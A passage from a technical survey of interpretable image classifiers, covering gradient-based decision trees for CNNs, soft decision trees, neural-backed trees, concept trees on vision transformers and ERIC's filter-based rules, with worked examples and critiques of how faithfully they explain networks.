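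The journal version, *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), separates the effect of the mask from that of the loss. The next table gives the results for VGG-16 on the Pascal animals. Location instability is the same measure used for the explanatory graph, and lower is better. Purity is the share of a filter's activation that falls inside the mask's region, measured before the mask removes the rest.

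| Measure | Ordinary network | Mask only | Mask and filter loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location instability, new top layer | 0.125 | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Location instability, layer below | 0.139 | 0.134 | 0.126 |
| Purity | not reported | 0.370 | 0.566 |

The decision tree uses the new top layer, where the filter loss did not improve stability. The mask accounts for the whole gain in stability over an ordinary network with the same number of layers. The loss concentrates the activations, but 43% of the activation still lies outside the region that is supposed to contain the part.

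The rebuilt networks were also less accurate at distinguishing one animal from other images. VGG-16's accuracy fell from 98.7% to 95.4% on the Pascal animals. But accuracy rose from 89.7% to 91.6% when a single network had to tell all six animals apart. Zhang and colleagues also note that the loss assumes one object per image, suits only high layers and cannot represent textures, and that a network with many categories would have few filters for each.

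### One weight per filter

Let x be the top layer's feature maps for one image, and y the class score before softmax. The fully connected layers consist of weighted sums and ReLU steps, so for a given image the score is a weighted sum of the entries in x plus a constant:

y = Σ g(h,w,d) · x(h,w,d) + b, where g = ∂y/∂x.

Here h and w give the position, d gives the filter, and g is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with that entry. The weights differ between images because different ReLUs are active for each image.

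VGG-16 has about 100,000 such weights per image. Zhang and colleagues reduce them to one per filter by setting

x(d) = (1/s_d) Σ x(h,w,d) and g(d) = (s_d/L²) Σ ∂y/∂x(h,w,d),

where the sums run over the L² positions and s_d is the filter's average activation across images. This gives y ≈ gᵀx + b, which is the sum of each filter's strength times its weight, plus a constant. They rescale g to length 1, along with y and b, and call it the rationale of the prediction.

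The researchers justify this reduction by saying that each filter has only one peak. But averaging the gradient over positions is accurate only if the gradient is about the same everywhere, and a single peak doesn't guarantee that. Suppose the only nonzero activation in a 2 by 2 map is 6, at a position where the gradient is 0.5, and the gradient is 0.1 at the other three positions. The filter contributes 6 × 0.5 = 3 to the sum, but the average gradient is 0.2, so the shortened formula gives 6 × 0.2 = 1.2.

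### Merging images into decision modes

Each tree covers one category. Every training image of that category starts as a leaf with its own rationale, gᵢ, and all the leaves are children of the root. The algorithm then merges two of the root's children by placing them under a new node, which becomes a child of the root. It repeats this until no merge improves the tree.

Each new node v has a decision mode, a rationale that its group of images shares. The mode predicts the score of an image as

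h_v(x) = wᵀx + b, with w = α ∘ ḡ.

The vector ḡ has length 1 and maximises the sum of its cosines with the rationales in the group. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way. The vector α contains a 1 for each filter the node keeps and a 0 for each filter it drops. The symbol ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

For example, two images might have rationales (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0) over three filters, for the head, torso and feet. The network puts more weight on the head in the first image and on the torso in the second. The rationales sum to (1.4, 1.4, 0), and scaling this to length 1 gives ḡ = (0.71, 0.71, 0). The cosine between ḡ and each original is 0.8 × 0.71 + 0.6 × 0.71, or about 0.99. The merged node stays close to the direction of both rationales, but it no longer records which image depended more on the head.

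The algorithm chooses the mask α and the constant b by minimising

(1/|Ω_v|) Σ (wᵀxᵢ + b − yᵢ)² + λ‖α‖₁,

where Ω_v is the group of images and ‖α‖₁ is the number of filters kept. The penalty λ is 10⁻⁶ times the square root of the group's size. In a group of 100 images, keeping a filter costs 0.00001, so the filter stays only if dropping it would increase the mean squared error by more than that.

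This formula can drop important filters as well as minor ones. If a head filter adds 0.3 to the score of every image in the group, the algorithm can remove the filter, increase b by 0.3, and predict the scores equally well. The explanation would then omit a filter that every prediction in the group relied on. The mask preserves the filters whose contributions vary from image to image.

To decide which nodes to merge, the algorithm tries to maximise

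E = [∏ P(xᵢ) / ∏ Q(xᵢ)] · e^(−β|V|),

where the products run over the images of the target category and |V| is the number of children of the root. Q is the starting tree, and P(xᵢ) measures how well the current tree separates image i from the rest:

P(xᵢ) = exp(γ ĥ(xᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(γ ĥ(xⱼ)).

Here ĥ is the score from the best-matching child of the root, γ is a scaling constant, and the sum in the denominator includes images of other categories. The constant β, unrelated to the one in the templates, is 1. Each merge reduces |V| by one, so log E changes by 1 minus the tree's loss in separation.

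The algorithm chooses the merge with the largest gain per image. For example, if merging two leaves reduces separation by 0.3, the gain is 0.7, or 0.35 per image. Merging two groups of ten images might reduce separation by only 0.1, but the gain of 0.9 is 0.045 per image, so the algorithm merges the leaves first. It stops when no merge would increase log E.

This tree is closer to a hierarchy of clusters than to the heart-disease tree described earlier, because its nodes contain no tests such as "is cholesterol above 200?". Zhang and Zhu note in their survey that the tree "is not designed for classification".

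### From a node to a statement about the head

To explain a new prediction, the method computes the image's rationale gᵢ from the CNN. It then starts at the root and moves at each step to the child whose w has the highest cosine similarity to gᵢ. The resulting path, which the researchers call a parse tree, gives explanations that become more specific towards the leaves.

At any node on the path, each filter's contribution is its weight times its strength in the image, ρ = w ∘ x. Suppose the image with rationale (0.8, 0.6, 0) has filter strengths (1.2, 0.6, 0.9). At the merged node, the head filter contributes 0.71 × 1.2 = 0.85 and the torso filter 0.71 × 0.6 = 0.42, so the head accounts for 67% of the total and the torso for 33%. At the image's own leaf, the contributions are 0.96 and 0.36, or 73% and 27%.

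A real network has hundreds of filters, so the method also needs a table that assigns each filter to one part. For each part, such as the head, the method adds up the contributions of its filters, takes the absolute value of the sum, and divides by the total of these absolute values for all parts. In an example from the paper, a single head filter contributes 2.32% and a single feet filter 0.72%. Taking the absolute value hides whether a part raised or lowered the score. Because the contributions are summed first, two head filters contributing +0.3 and −0.3 would cancel out and make the head seem irrelevant.

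The researchers assigned filters to parts by hand for the ILSVRC animals. For the other two datasets, they gave each filter the name of the nearest annotated part, which for birds meant the breast, forehead, nape or tail. There was no label for background, so if a filter responded to the branch under a bird, the method would still credit its contribution to a part of the bird. A network that relied on branches, as the cow network relied on grass, would therefore appear to rely on parts such as the tail or breast.

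### What the tables show

Zhang and colleagues built trees for AlexNet, VGG-M, VGG-S and VGG-16, using the same three animal datasets they used for the explanatory graph. The next table shows their results for VGG-16 on the 30 ILSVRC animals. To test a level of the tree, they removed every node between that level and the root and connected the two directly.

| Level of the tree | Average number of nodes | Fit of filter contributions | Classification accuracy | Error in predicted score |
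|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 4.8 | 0.23 | 94.4% | 0.052 |
| 5th | 31.6 | 0.30 | 89.0% | 0.064 |
| 10th | 69.1 | 0.36 | 88.7% | 0.063 |
| 50th | 236.5 | 0.52 | 88.6% | 0.049 |
| 100th | 402.1 | 0.65 | 88.7% | 0.034 |
| Leaves | one per image | 1.00 | 87.8% | 0.00 |

The CNN itself reached 96.7%.

Fit compares a filter's contribution according to the node with its contribution according to the image's own rationale. It is the smaller value divided by the larger, or zero if the signs differ. The head and torso example has a fit of about 0.87. If the estimates for all filters were off by the same factor, a fit of 0.23 would mean they were off by a factor of more than four. Some of the shortfall may be deliberate, because a filter that the mask drops scores zero, but Zhang and colleagues do not report how many filters the masks keep.

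Across all the networks and datasets, fit ranged from 0.21 to 0.47 at the second level and from 0.37 to 0.82 at the hundredth. VGG-16 on the CUB200 birds had the lowest fit at both levels, and its hundredth level still had 430 nodes. Five decision modes are easy to read but describe individual predictions poorly, while several hundred describe them better but are too many to read comfortably.

The perfect scores in the bottom row do not measure the quality of the tree. A leaf's rationale is the image's own gᵢ, so the fit measure compares gᵢ ∘ xᵢ with itself. The score error is zero because each leaf has its own constant b and only one image to fit. These values are possible only for images that have their own leaves, so the fit and error figures describe images that went into the tree. The fit on new images could be lower.

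Accuracy falls as fit improves. The leaves reproduce the CNN's scores for animals of the target category exactly, but they have the lowest classification accuracy, at 87.8%. Zhang and colleagues explain that their method looks for modes common to the category and ignores other images, so a leaf can give a high score to a photograph of something else. The error column doesn't capture this because it covers only one of the two classes, which limits it as a measure of fidelity.

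The accuracy column doesn't measure fidelity either. For VGG-M, the second level of the tree was more accurate than the CNN on both datasets tested (95.7% against 94.2% on Pascal, and 97.2% against 96.0% on the birds). The paper does not report how often the tree and the CNN agreed.

### Removing a part's activations

The best evidence that the tree describes what the network's decisions are based on comes from an experiment on birds. The researchers deleted the activations of all filters assigned to a part, ran the rest of the CNN, and recorded how much the class score fell. They compared this drop with the tree's estimate of the part's contribution. Averaged over the four parts, the error was 1.3% of the average score at the tree's second level and 0.9% at its hundredth. The largest error was 2.8%, for the breast.

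Unlike the tests of the explanatory graph, this experiment changes the network and measures the effect. But the small errors are less reassuring than they look, because the formula averages the signed difference between the estimated and measured contributions, so errors in opposite directions cancel. If the tree overestimated the breast's contribution by 20% of the score in half of the images and underestimated it by 20% in the other half, the reported error would be zero. The paper also does not list the measured contributions, so readers cannot tell how large the errors are relative to them. An error of 2.8% would be small for a part that contributes half the score but very large for one that contributes 3%.

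An average of absolute errors would have been more informative and a better reference for fit. Zhang and colleagues call gᵢ ∘ xᵢ the "ground-truth" contribution in the fit measure, but gradient times activation is itself an approximation. For example, a score could be computed as y = 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b), where a and b are the responses of two head filters, so that it equals 1 if either filter responds fully and 0 if neither responds. If both responses are 1, a small change in either leaves the score at 1, so both gradients and both contributions are zero. Yet setting both activations to 0 reduces the score from 1 to 0. A tree that gave these filters no credit would have perfect fit even though the prediction depends on them.

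### The network that the tree explains

The tree explains a rebuilt CNN, although the paper's abstract describes it as explaining a pre-trained one. The researchers took convolutional layers trained on ImageNet, converted the top one into an interpretable layer, and added another interpretable layer above it. They initialised the new top layer and the fully connected layers afresh, then fine-tuned the network to separate a single category from random images. *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (2022) calls the need to retrain the whole network an "apparent shortcoming". Someone asking why an existing medical classifier flagged a scan would get an explanation of a different classifier.

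The CNN accuracies in the tree paper match those of the interpretable networks in the filter-loss paper for every combination of network and dataset that both report, so the accuracy losses from the two steps can be added. On the ILSVRC animals, an ordinary VGG-16 misclassified 1.4% of images, the interpretable network 3.3%, and the second level of the tree 5.6%.

None of the four networks has skip connections, the defining feature of ResNets, which add a layer's input to its output. The filter loss does not suit networks with these connections, because a feature map then contains patterns from several filters. *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2021), which has the same senior author, replaces the loss. Shen, Wei and colleagues observe that the original can represent only parts in "ball-like areas" and that CNNs usually use several filters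 together for one part. Their loss sorts the filters into groups, rewarding similar feature maps within a group and different ones between groups. It allows regions without a fixed shape, such as the sky. They applied it to ResNets and DenseNets as well as VGG networks, but did not build decision trees from the results.

The tree also cannot classify an image without the CNN, because choosing a branch requires gᵢ, which comes from running the CNN on the image and computing its gradient. TREPAN's trees, once grown, could classify a new patient without the network. The method builds the tree only from images of the target category, so the tree has no decision modes for why the network rejects an image. It also starts at the top convolutional layer, so it does not explain how the earlier layers turn pixels into the response of a "head" filter.

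Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the tree gives only an approximate explanation, for two reasons. The filter loss ties filters to parts only roughly, so unrelated things activate some filters in difficult images. Each node also leaves out filters considered insignificant.

### Gradients or distillation

Zhang and colleagues contrast their tree with distilled trees, which they say mainly serve classification and do not explain predictions in terms of object parts. They argue that a tree built from gradients reflects the CNN's predictions "more directly and strictly".

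A good reason to prefer gradients is that a distilled tree can match the network's outputs by using different features, as the cow-shaped surrogate did. The weights in gᵢ come from the network's own calculation for each image, so if the score is insensitive to the mouth filters, their weights will be small. But this argument applies most strongly to the leaves, which only restate the gradient for each image. The tree contributes by merging them, and the low fit at the second level shows how much of the direct link to the network is lost in the process.

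Later researchers kept the grouping but dropped the retraining and the tree. In *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) calculate how relevant each filter is to a prediction and cluster the resulting vectors within each class. A cluster, which they call a prediction strategy, plays much the same role as a decision mode, but their vectors combine a filter's weight with its activation, whereas the tree compares only weights. The method works on unmodified networks, including ResNet-18.

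Dreyer and colleagues show example images for each filter and let the user interpret them, rather than matching filters to a list of body parts. This takes more work but allows the background to appear in the explanation. The strategies they found in networks trained on ImageNet included cats in cartons, dogs with tennis balls, and white wolves behind fences. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) applies the same clustering to networks that outline or locate objects, and flags unusual new predictions by their distance to the nearest cluster.

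## Trees that copy a network's outputs and trees that replace its last layer

A tree distilled from a network can be useful even if it explains nothing about that network. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, trained a tree on a network's outputs so that people could use the tree instead of the network. They thought it wise to give up on understanding a deep network through its hidden units, because the effect of one unit depends on all the others in its layer. Their tree imitates the network's outputs but, they wrote, "works in a completely different way".

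*NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020), short for "neural-backed decision tree", replaces only the network's last layer with a tree. Because the tree itself performs the last step of the classification, it necessarily matches that step. It does not show how much of the computation happens there.

### A soft tree on raw pixels

An ordinary decision tree sends each input down one branch. A soft tree sends it down both, with a probability for each. In Frosst and Hinton's tree, every inner node i has a bias and one weight for each pixel of the image, and the probability of going right is

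pᵢ(x) = σ(β(x·wᵢ + bᵢ)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and β sets how abrupt the choice is. If the weighted sum plus bias is 1, the probability of going right is 73% with β = 1 and 99% with β = 5. Frosst and Hinton call the weights at a node a filter, but they cover the whole image, whereas a CNN's filter covers a small patch and slides.

Each leaf ℓ holds a probability distribution over the classes, Q^ℓ. Training sets this distribution, and afterwards it is the same for every image. Multiplying the branch probabilities on the way to a leaf gives its path probability, P^ℓ(x). The researchers choose the size of the tree in advance and then adjust all its weights together, in small steps that reduce the loss

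L(x) = −Σ_ℓ P^ℓ(x) Σ_k T_k log Q^ℓ_k,

where T is the target distribution over the classes k. A leaf increases the loss if it gives a low probability to a class that the target favours, and the increase is larger if the image is likely to reach that leaf. (The formula printed in the paper has another logarithm around the whole sum, which would mean taking the logarithm of a negative number. The version here follows the paper's description in words.)

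The target T mixes the true label with the network's output. An output of 70% for "3" and 30% for "8" carries more information than the label "3" alone, because it shows that the image also resembles an 8. But where the network is wrong, the mixture trains the tree to depart from the network's output. If that image was really an 8, an equal mixture would give 65% to "8", and the tree would learn to correct the network's mistake. Such corrections improve a tree that replaces the network's last layer, but they make a surrogate tree less faithful to the network it is meant to copy.

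Without a further constraint, training tended to get stuck with some nodes sending almost everything to one side. The researchers therefore added a penalty for unbalanced nodes,

C = −λ Σᵢ [0.5 log αᵢ + 0.5 log(1 − αᵢ)],

where αᵢ is the average probability of going right at node i, with each image weighted by its chance of reaching the node. Leaving out λ, a node adds 0.69 if it splits the images evenly, 1.20 if it sends 90% to one side, and 2.31 if it sends 99%. An even split makes less sense near the leaves, where a node may only have to separate two classes of unequal size. The researchers halved the penalty with each level of depth, and they averaged α over a longer stretch of training at deeper nodes, which few images reach.

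The finished tree can produce an answer in two ways. The first uses the distribution at the leaf with the highest path probability, and the explanation is then the list of pixel weights and branches on the way to that leaf. The second averages the distributions of all the leaves, weighted by their path probabilities. Suppose four leaves have path probabilities of 0.40, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, and the first leaf gives 90% to "8" and 10% to "3" while the other three give the reverse. The first method then predicts "8", while the second predicts "3" with a probability of 58%.

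Averaging over the leaves was marginally more accurate in the experiments, but it makes the explanation much longer. In a tree of depth 8, it involves all 255 nodes instead of the eight on a single path. Frosst and Hinton used the single leaf for their results.

Some nodes are quite readable. In a tree of depth 4 trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, one node only had to separate 3s from 8s. Its weights marked the two areas where extra strokes would close a 3 into an 8. In a tree for the game Connect4, the root separated games with pieces at the edges of the board from those with pieces in the centre.

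### Accuracy without agreement

The next table gives the test accuracies. The Connect4 task is to predict a game's result from the board, and the Letter task is to identify capital letters from numerical measurements of their shapes. The MNIST and Connect4 trees had a depth of 8, and the Letter trees had a depth of 9.

| Dataset | Tree trained on labels alone | Tree trained with network outputs | Network |
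|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Connect4 | 78.63% | 80.60% | not reported |
| Letter | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% (several networks combined) |

Distillation helped in all three cases, and on MNIST it closed about half of the accuracy gap between the tree and the CNN. Frosst and Hinton did not report fidelity, or how often the tree and the network agreed, but it can be bounded from their error rates. The MNIST tree was wrong on 3.24% of test images and the CNN on 0.79%, so they disagreed on at least 2.45% of the images (the difference) and at most 4.03% (the sum). Fidelity was therefore between 95.97% and 97.55%.

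That is high, but at least three quarters of the tree's mistakes are on digits that the CNN classified correctly. On the Letter data, the same calculation shows that the tree and the networks disagree on between 14.9% and 23.1% of letters. The tree's explanation would therefore be for an answer the networks didn't give on at least one letter in seven.

This should not count as a failure, because Frosst and Hinton offer the tree as the model to use when an explanation is essential. The tree makes the decision itself, so an explanation taken from the tree is exactly right for that decision. TREPAN's trees, by contrast, were meant to describe the network. The pixel weights for 3 and 8 show how the soft tree tells the digits apart, but they are not evidence that the CNN compares the same two areas.

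The more serious limit is scale. Pixel weights that cover the whole image suit centred digits better than photographs, in which a dog could be anywhere. Wan and colleagues observe that these trees perform poorly on standard image classification tasks. Li and colleagues compared versions of the trees on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, using small CNNs instead of pixel weights at the nodes. Trees whose leaf distributions were the same for every input did worst when gradient descent trained the leaves together with the rest of the tree, as Frosst and Hinton had done.

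Li and colleagues used a better training method for the leaves and got a tree with partly recognisable categories. When they repeated the training from a different random start, no inner node matched a recognisable category. The readable nodes in the digit tree may also be partly due to a lucky random start, although Frosst and Hinton used a different method.

### A tree from the last layer's weights

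The final layer of a CNN has one vector of weights for each class, which it applies to the features from the layers below to compute the class score. Classes with similar vectors tend to get similar scores. Wan and colleagues use the similarity between vectors to arrange the classes in a tree. They scale each vector to length 1 and run a standard clustering algorithm that repeatedly merges the closest groups until only one is left. Each class becomes a leaf, and each inner node gets the average of the weight vectors of the classes below it.

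Here is an invented example with four classes and two features. The image is a ship, and both of its features equal 1.

| Class | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (3, −1) | 2.0 |
| Dog | (2.8, −1) | 1.8 |
| Ship | (−1, 4) | 3.0 |
| Truck | (−2, 2) | 0.0 |

The clustering joins cat with dog and ship with truck. The average weights are (2.9, −1) for the animals and (−1.5, 3) for the vehicles, so the two groups score 1.9 and 1.5. Softmax turns these scores into 60% for animals and 40% for vehicles. Among the animals, the scores of 2.0 and 1.8 give 55% for cat and 45% for dog. Among the vehicles, ship gets 95% and truck 5%.

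A classic tree would take the animal branch at the root and end at "cat". Wan and colleagues call this hard inference. Their alternative, soft inference, multiplies the probabilities along each path, which gives 33% for cat, 27% for dog, 38% for ship and 2% for truck. Ship, the correct answer, scores highest because the two probabilities at the root are fairly close, while ship is far more likely than truck at the next node.

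The tree's prediction can differ from that of the layer it replaces. If the truck's weights were (−3, 2), its score would fall to −1 and the vehicles' average to 1.0. The path probabilities would then be 39% for cat and 28% for ship. The tree would predict "cat" only because the truck's score was lower, while the original layer would still give ship the highest score.

To make the tree accurate, the researchers train the network with a tree loss:

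L = β_t · CE(ordinary output, label) + ω_t · CE(path probabilities, label).

CE is cross-entropy, here minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. The weight ω_t starts at zero and grows during training, to 0.5 on the CIFAR datasets and 5 on larger ones, while β_t shrinks. The targets are the true labels, not another network's outputs, so this is not distillation. Where they could, the researchers trained a new network from scratch with this loss, using the tree from the old one.

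The next table shows how much the training matters. All the networks are ResNet-18s. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes and TinyImageNet has 200. A standard algorithm grew the classic tree from the network's features.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 94.97% | 75.92% | 64.13% |
| Classic tree on its features | 93.97% | 64.45% | 52.09% |
| Neural-backed tree, no tree loss | 94.38% | 61.93% | 45.51% |
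| Neural-backed tree with tree loss | 94.82% | 77.09% | 64.23% |
| Retrained network, ordinary last layer | not reported | 76.96% | 66.55% |

On ImageNet, with an EfficientNet instead of the ResNet, the neural-backed tree reached 76.60% accuracy and the original network 77.23%. Wan and colleagues report that running a classic tree on the features lowers accuracy by up to 11%, but their results include a 12-point drop on TinyImageNet, where another tree algorithm's accuracy was as low as 15.63%.

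These are strong results for a tree, and the method also works on large photographs, unlike Frosst and Hinton's tree. However, they were obtained with a retrained network. A neural-backed tree built from an existing CIFAR-100 network without further training predicts a different class from that network on at least 14% of images. Like the tree of part contributions, it would be a poor explanation of a classifier already in use.

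The bottom row of the table is the fairest comparison because the tree and the ordinary layer there share the same retrained features. The two are about equal on CIFAR-100, but the ordinary layer is 2.3 points better on TinyImageNet, so the tree's apparent match with the original network comes partly from the improved features.

### What a path through the tree explains

Wan and colleagues show in an appendix that an inner node's score is the average of the scores of the classes below it, so the whole tree can run on the network's class scores without access to its features, filters or weights. An explanation such as "Animal (90%)" means that the animal classes scored 2.2 higher on average than the classes in the other branch, a difference that softmax converts to 90%. This accurately describes how the model reached its answer but doesn't explain why the animal scores were high.

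A neural-backed tree for the network that recognised cows by the grass might go from "animal" to "mammal" to "cow". Every step would be faithful, but the tree would not show the network's reliance on grass, which arises in earlier layers. Li and colleagues make a similar criticism. They find it unsurprising that the tree is nearly as accurate as the network, since only the last linear layer has changed. They also argue that a tree fed with learned features loses much of its interpretability because it does not explain how the image leads to the prediction.

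Even within the last step, a displayed path can mislead. The accuracies above come from soft inference, which compares all the leaves. For the ship image, the path to the answer is "vehicle (40%), ship (95%)", so the answer lies in a branch that was less likely at the root. Hard inference follows a single path, which is therefore the actual sequence of decisions, but it lowers the ResNet-18's accuracy to 74.29% on CIFAR-100 and 61.60% on TinyImageNet.

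It is also doubtful how much the tree's shape has to do with the network's weights. Kang and Lin (2021), in *Computing Class Hierarchies from Classifiers*, built trees from a confusion matrix, which records how often a classifier mistakes each class for another. They averaged the two error rates for each pair of classes, such as cats taken for dogs and dogs taken for cats, and merged the classes that the classifier confused most. They then trained networks with Wan and colleagues' loss, using these trees instead of the ones built from the weights. Accuracy was slightly higher in three of four comparisons, for example 83.22% against 82.97% for a WideResNet on CIFAR-100, but lower for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, at 76.16% against 77.09%.

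The differences are small enough that neither method is clearly better, even though one needs the network's weights and the other needs only a list of its mistakes. Kang and Lin obtained from a ResNet-10's mistakes the same CIFAR-10 tree that Wan and colleagues had built from the weights of a more accurate WideResNet. Both trees seem to record which classes look alike in the data, and any reasonably good classifier would reflect that.

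### Names for the nodes

The clustering produces unnamed groups, which Wan and colleagues name using WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns from general to specific. Each node gets the name of the most specific category that contains all the classes under it, so a node above cat and dog becomes "mammal". Any set of nouns has some common category in WordNet, so every node gets a name whether or not the name describes what its classes share. For instance, clustering the weights of a ResNet-10 groups frog, cat and airplane together.

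The researchers acknowledge that WordNet has no entries for many visual similarities. For example, pencils and wires are both cylindrical, and fish and boats both appear in water. They therefore treat a node's name as a hypothesis and test it on classes that the network never saw in training. If a node separates animals from vehicles, it should send elephants to the animal side. At the root of a WideResNet's tree, accuracy on unseen animals and vehicles was between 80% and 95%.

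This test is useful because it can show that a node's name is wrong. The model sent 88% of seashore pictures to a group of vehicles with blue surroundings, mostly to "ship", although the pictures contained no vehicle. Water was apparently enough, which the name "vehicle" does not convey. The elephant test alone would have missed this, since a node can sort elephants correctly and still depend on the background for ships.

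Training with the tree loss improved the nodes' accuracy on unseen classes. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the node separating animals from vehicles was right on 74.79% of images from 71 unseen classes, while the ordinary network's answer fell in the right category for 66.08%. For carnivores and hoofed animals, the figures were 67.78% and 51.37%. These results partly support the nodes' names, but the nodes still misclassified a quarter to a third of the unseen images.

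### Surveys of trust

Wan and colleagues call a model interpretable if a person can tell when it has made a sizable mistake. They tested this with surveys on CIFAR-10 models that compared the tree's explanations with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced a prediction.

In one survey, each person saw explanations for three images, one of which the model had misclassified, and had to pick out the mistake without seeing the final prediction. People found it in 237 of 600 responses with the tree and 87 of 600 with saliency maps. The researchers describe this as nearly three times better, but much of that ratio comes from saliency maps doing far worse than chance. Random guessing would be right about 200 times in 600, or 33%, compared with just under 40% for people using the tree. The task was also hard with the tree because the survey hid the last branch, where about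 37% of the tree's errors occur.

Another survey used images so blurred that people could classify only 27.2% of them unaided. The researchers then showed people two suggestions, one from the tree with its path and one from the ordinary network with a saliency map. They chose images on which the suggestions differed, with each model right on 30% and both wrong on the remaining 40%. People agreed with the tree in 312 of 600 responses and with the network in 167. Wan and colleagues interpret this as improved trust, but the two models were equally accurate on these images, so the extra trust had no basis in accuracy.

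In the final survey, people saw images on which both models gave the same answer and were asked which explanation came from the more trustworthy expert. Of the 374 people who chose one, 65.9% preferred the tree. The figure rose to 73.5% when both models were wrong. A path like "animal, mammal, cat" is easy to follow, which seems to make wrong answers more convincing too. These two surveys measure how plausible people find the explanations, not how faithful the explanations are to the models.

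### Trees on vision transformers

Many newer image models are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare them with one another instead of sliding filters across the image. A neural-backed tree can work with these models too, because it needs only class scores. In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) built trees on a vision-transformer version of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They also tried to fill the gap in Wan and colleagues' explanations by giving each node a set of phrases to test, such as "pointed ears".

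CLIP represents images and phrases as lists of numbers in the same space, so a phrase's activation is the similarity between its list and the image's. Each node multiplies the activations of its own phrases by learned weights to get a probability for each branch. As in a neural-backed tree, multiplying the branch probabilities along the path to a class gives the probability of that class. The researchers build the tree by clustering the average CLIP representation of each class, and a language model supplies the names and candidate phrases. CLIP stays fixed, which avoids the problem with retrained networks.

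They also tested the tree with the phrases removed, which makes it similar to a neural-backed tree. The next table compares both versions with an ordinary linear layer on the same CLIP features. UCF101 contains human actions and CUB200 contains bird species.

| Last step | CIFAR-10 | UCF101 | CUB200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear layer | 94.75% | 94.52% | 72.40% |
| Tree without phrases | 94.67% | 93.73% | 72.14% |
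| Tree with phrases | 92.26% | 85.44% | 65.79% |

The tree barely lowers accuracy, but the phrases lower it by 2 to 9 points. Most of the accuracy that makes neural-backed trees attractive therefore depends on having no readable test at the nodes.

Wang and Paschke also ran controls of the kind *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends. They kept the phrases but replaced the tree with one that grouped the classes at random. On CIFAR-10, the random tree reached 90.82% accuracy, compared with 91.00% for a tree built from class weights and 92.26% for their own. The random tree was about 6 points behind the tree built from class weights on CUB200, and about 10 points behind it on TinyImageNet. So high accuracy on a dataset with few classes is very weak evidence that the groups in a tree are meaningful.

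In another control, they replaced the phrases with random strings of dictionary words. Accuracy fell from 91.59% to 76.46% on CIFAR-10, but only from 70.79% to 64.89% on TinyImageNet. Evidently, a node can use a phrase as a measurement of the image whatever the words mean. Even a sensible phrase may not describe the image. The path for one photograph of a belted kingfisher included "orange streaks", which the bird did not have.

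Li and colleagues describe an earlier design for vision transformers, ViT-NeT, whose nodes compare the image with learned example patches instead of phrases. Each leaf is itself a classifier, which helps accuracy but means that reaching a leaf does not determine the class. When Li and colleagues used an algorithm to search for the best tree with such leaves, the result often shrank to a single branch, which is an ordinary classifier.

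Mesabah, Elmansoury and colleagues (2026), in *MYOPIA*, tested how accurately models classify images when they answer a decision tree's questions one at a time. A language model drafted trees for four image datasets and people refined them, so the trees were not extracted from a network. GPT-4o, Qwen-VL Max and LLaMA-3.2 11B Vision then classified images by answering the trees' questions, starting at the root. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, this was less accurate than asking for the class directly.

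All three models were better at recalling whether a class has an attribute than at recognising that attribute in a picture, by 9.5 to 13.8 percentage points on average. They could presumably classify many of these images from other evidence that the tree's questions did not cover. The three models are well behind the current best, and newer ones may do better.

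## Logical rules over active filters

Wang and Paschke took the phrases at the nodes of their trees from a language model, but ERIC and NeSyFOLD build their rules from the CNN's own filters. Both methods mark each filter in a convolutional layer as on or off for a given image, then learn rules such as "if the crowd filter is on and the grass filter is off, the scene is a street". These rules replace all the layers above the filters.

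### From a feature map to a bit

Townsend and colleagues designed ERIC for CNNs that have already finished training, so it needs neither retraining nor part labels. For each image, ERIC adds up the absolute values in a filter's feature map. This sum is the map's l1 norm. The filter's threshold is its mean norm over the n training images:

θ_k = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖A_{i,k}‖₁,

where A_{i,k} is the feature map of filter k for image i. The filter is on if its norm exceeds the threshold and off otherwise.

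The table below follows one photograph through these steps. The labels come from ERIC's road-scene experiment, and the numbers are invented.

| Filter | Threshold | Norm for this photograph | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 40 | 55 | on |
| Grass | 30 | 12 | off |
| Tree trunk | 25 | 24 | off |
| Treetops | 20 | 90 | on |

One of the rules that Townsend and colleagues extracted is

crowd AND NOT grass → street.

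Both conditions hold, so the program classifies the photograph as a street.

Converting filter activations to bits discards much of their information. The tree-trunk filter's norm is one unit below its threshold and the treetops filter's is 70 above, but the rules receive only "off" and "on". If a filter's norm lies between 49 and 51 in every photograph, a threshold of 50 turns small differences into opposite states. Taking the norm also discards position, because a crowd adds the same amount wherever it appears in the photograph. At the usual input size, VGG-16's last convolutional layer outputs 512 maps of 7 by 7 entries after pooling, so ERIC reduces 25,088 numbers to 512 bits.

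### Trees from the output downwards

ERIC then grows a decision tree that predicts the CNN's output from these bits. The algorithm resembles C4.5 but chooses its tests by the Gini index, 1 − Σ p_c², where p_c is the share of class c at a node. An even mix of two classes scores 0.5, and a 90:10 mix scores 0.18. Each path from the root to a leaf becomes a rule. ERIC merges rules where it can. For example, "A and B → street" and "A and not B → street" become "A → street".

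A rule's conditions can be negative, whereas the explanatory graph records only parts that are present. One ERIC rule classifies a scene as a desert road if the grass filter is on and three tree filters are off. This network had to choose only between desert roads, forest roads and streets. The rule would make little sense for a network that also recognised other places with grass and no trees, such as football pitches.

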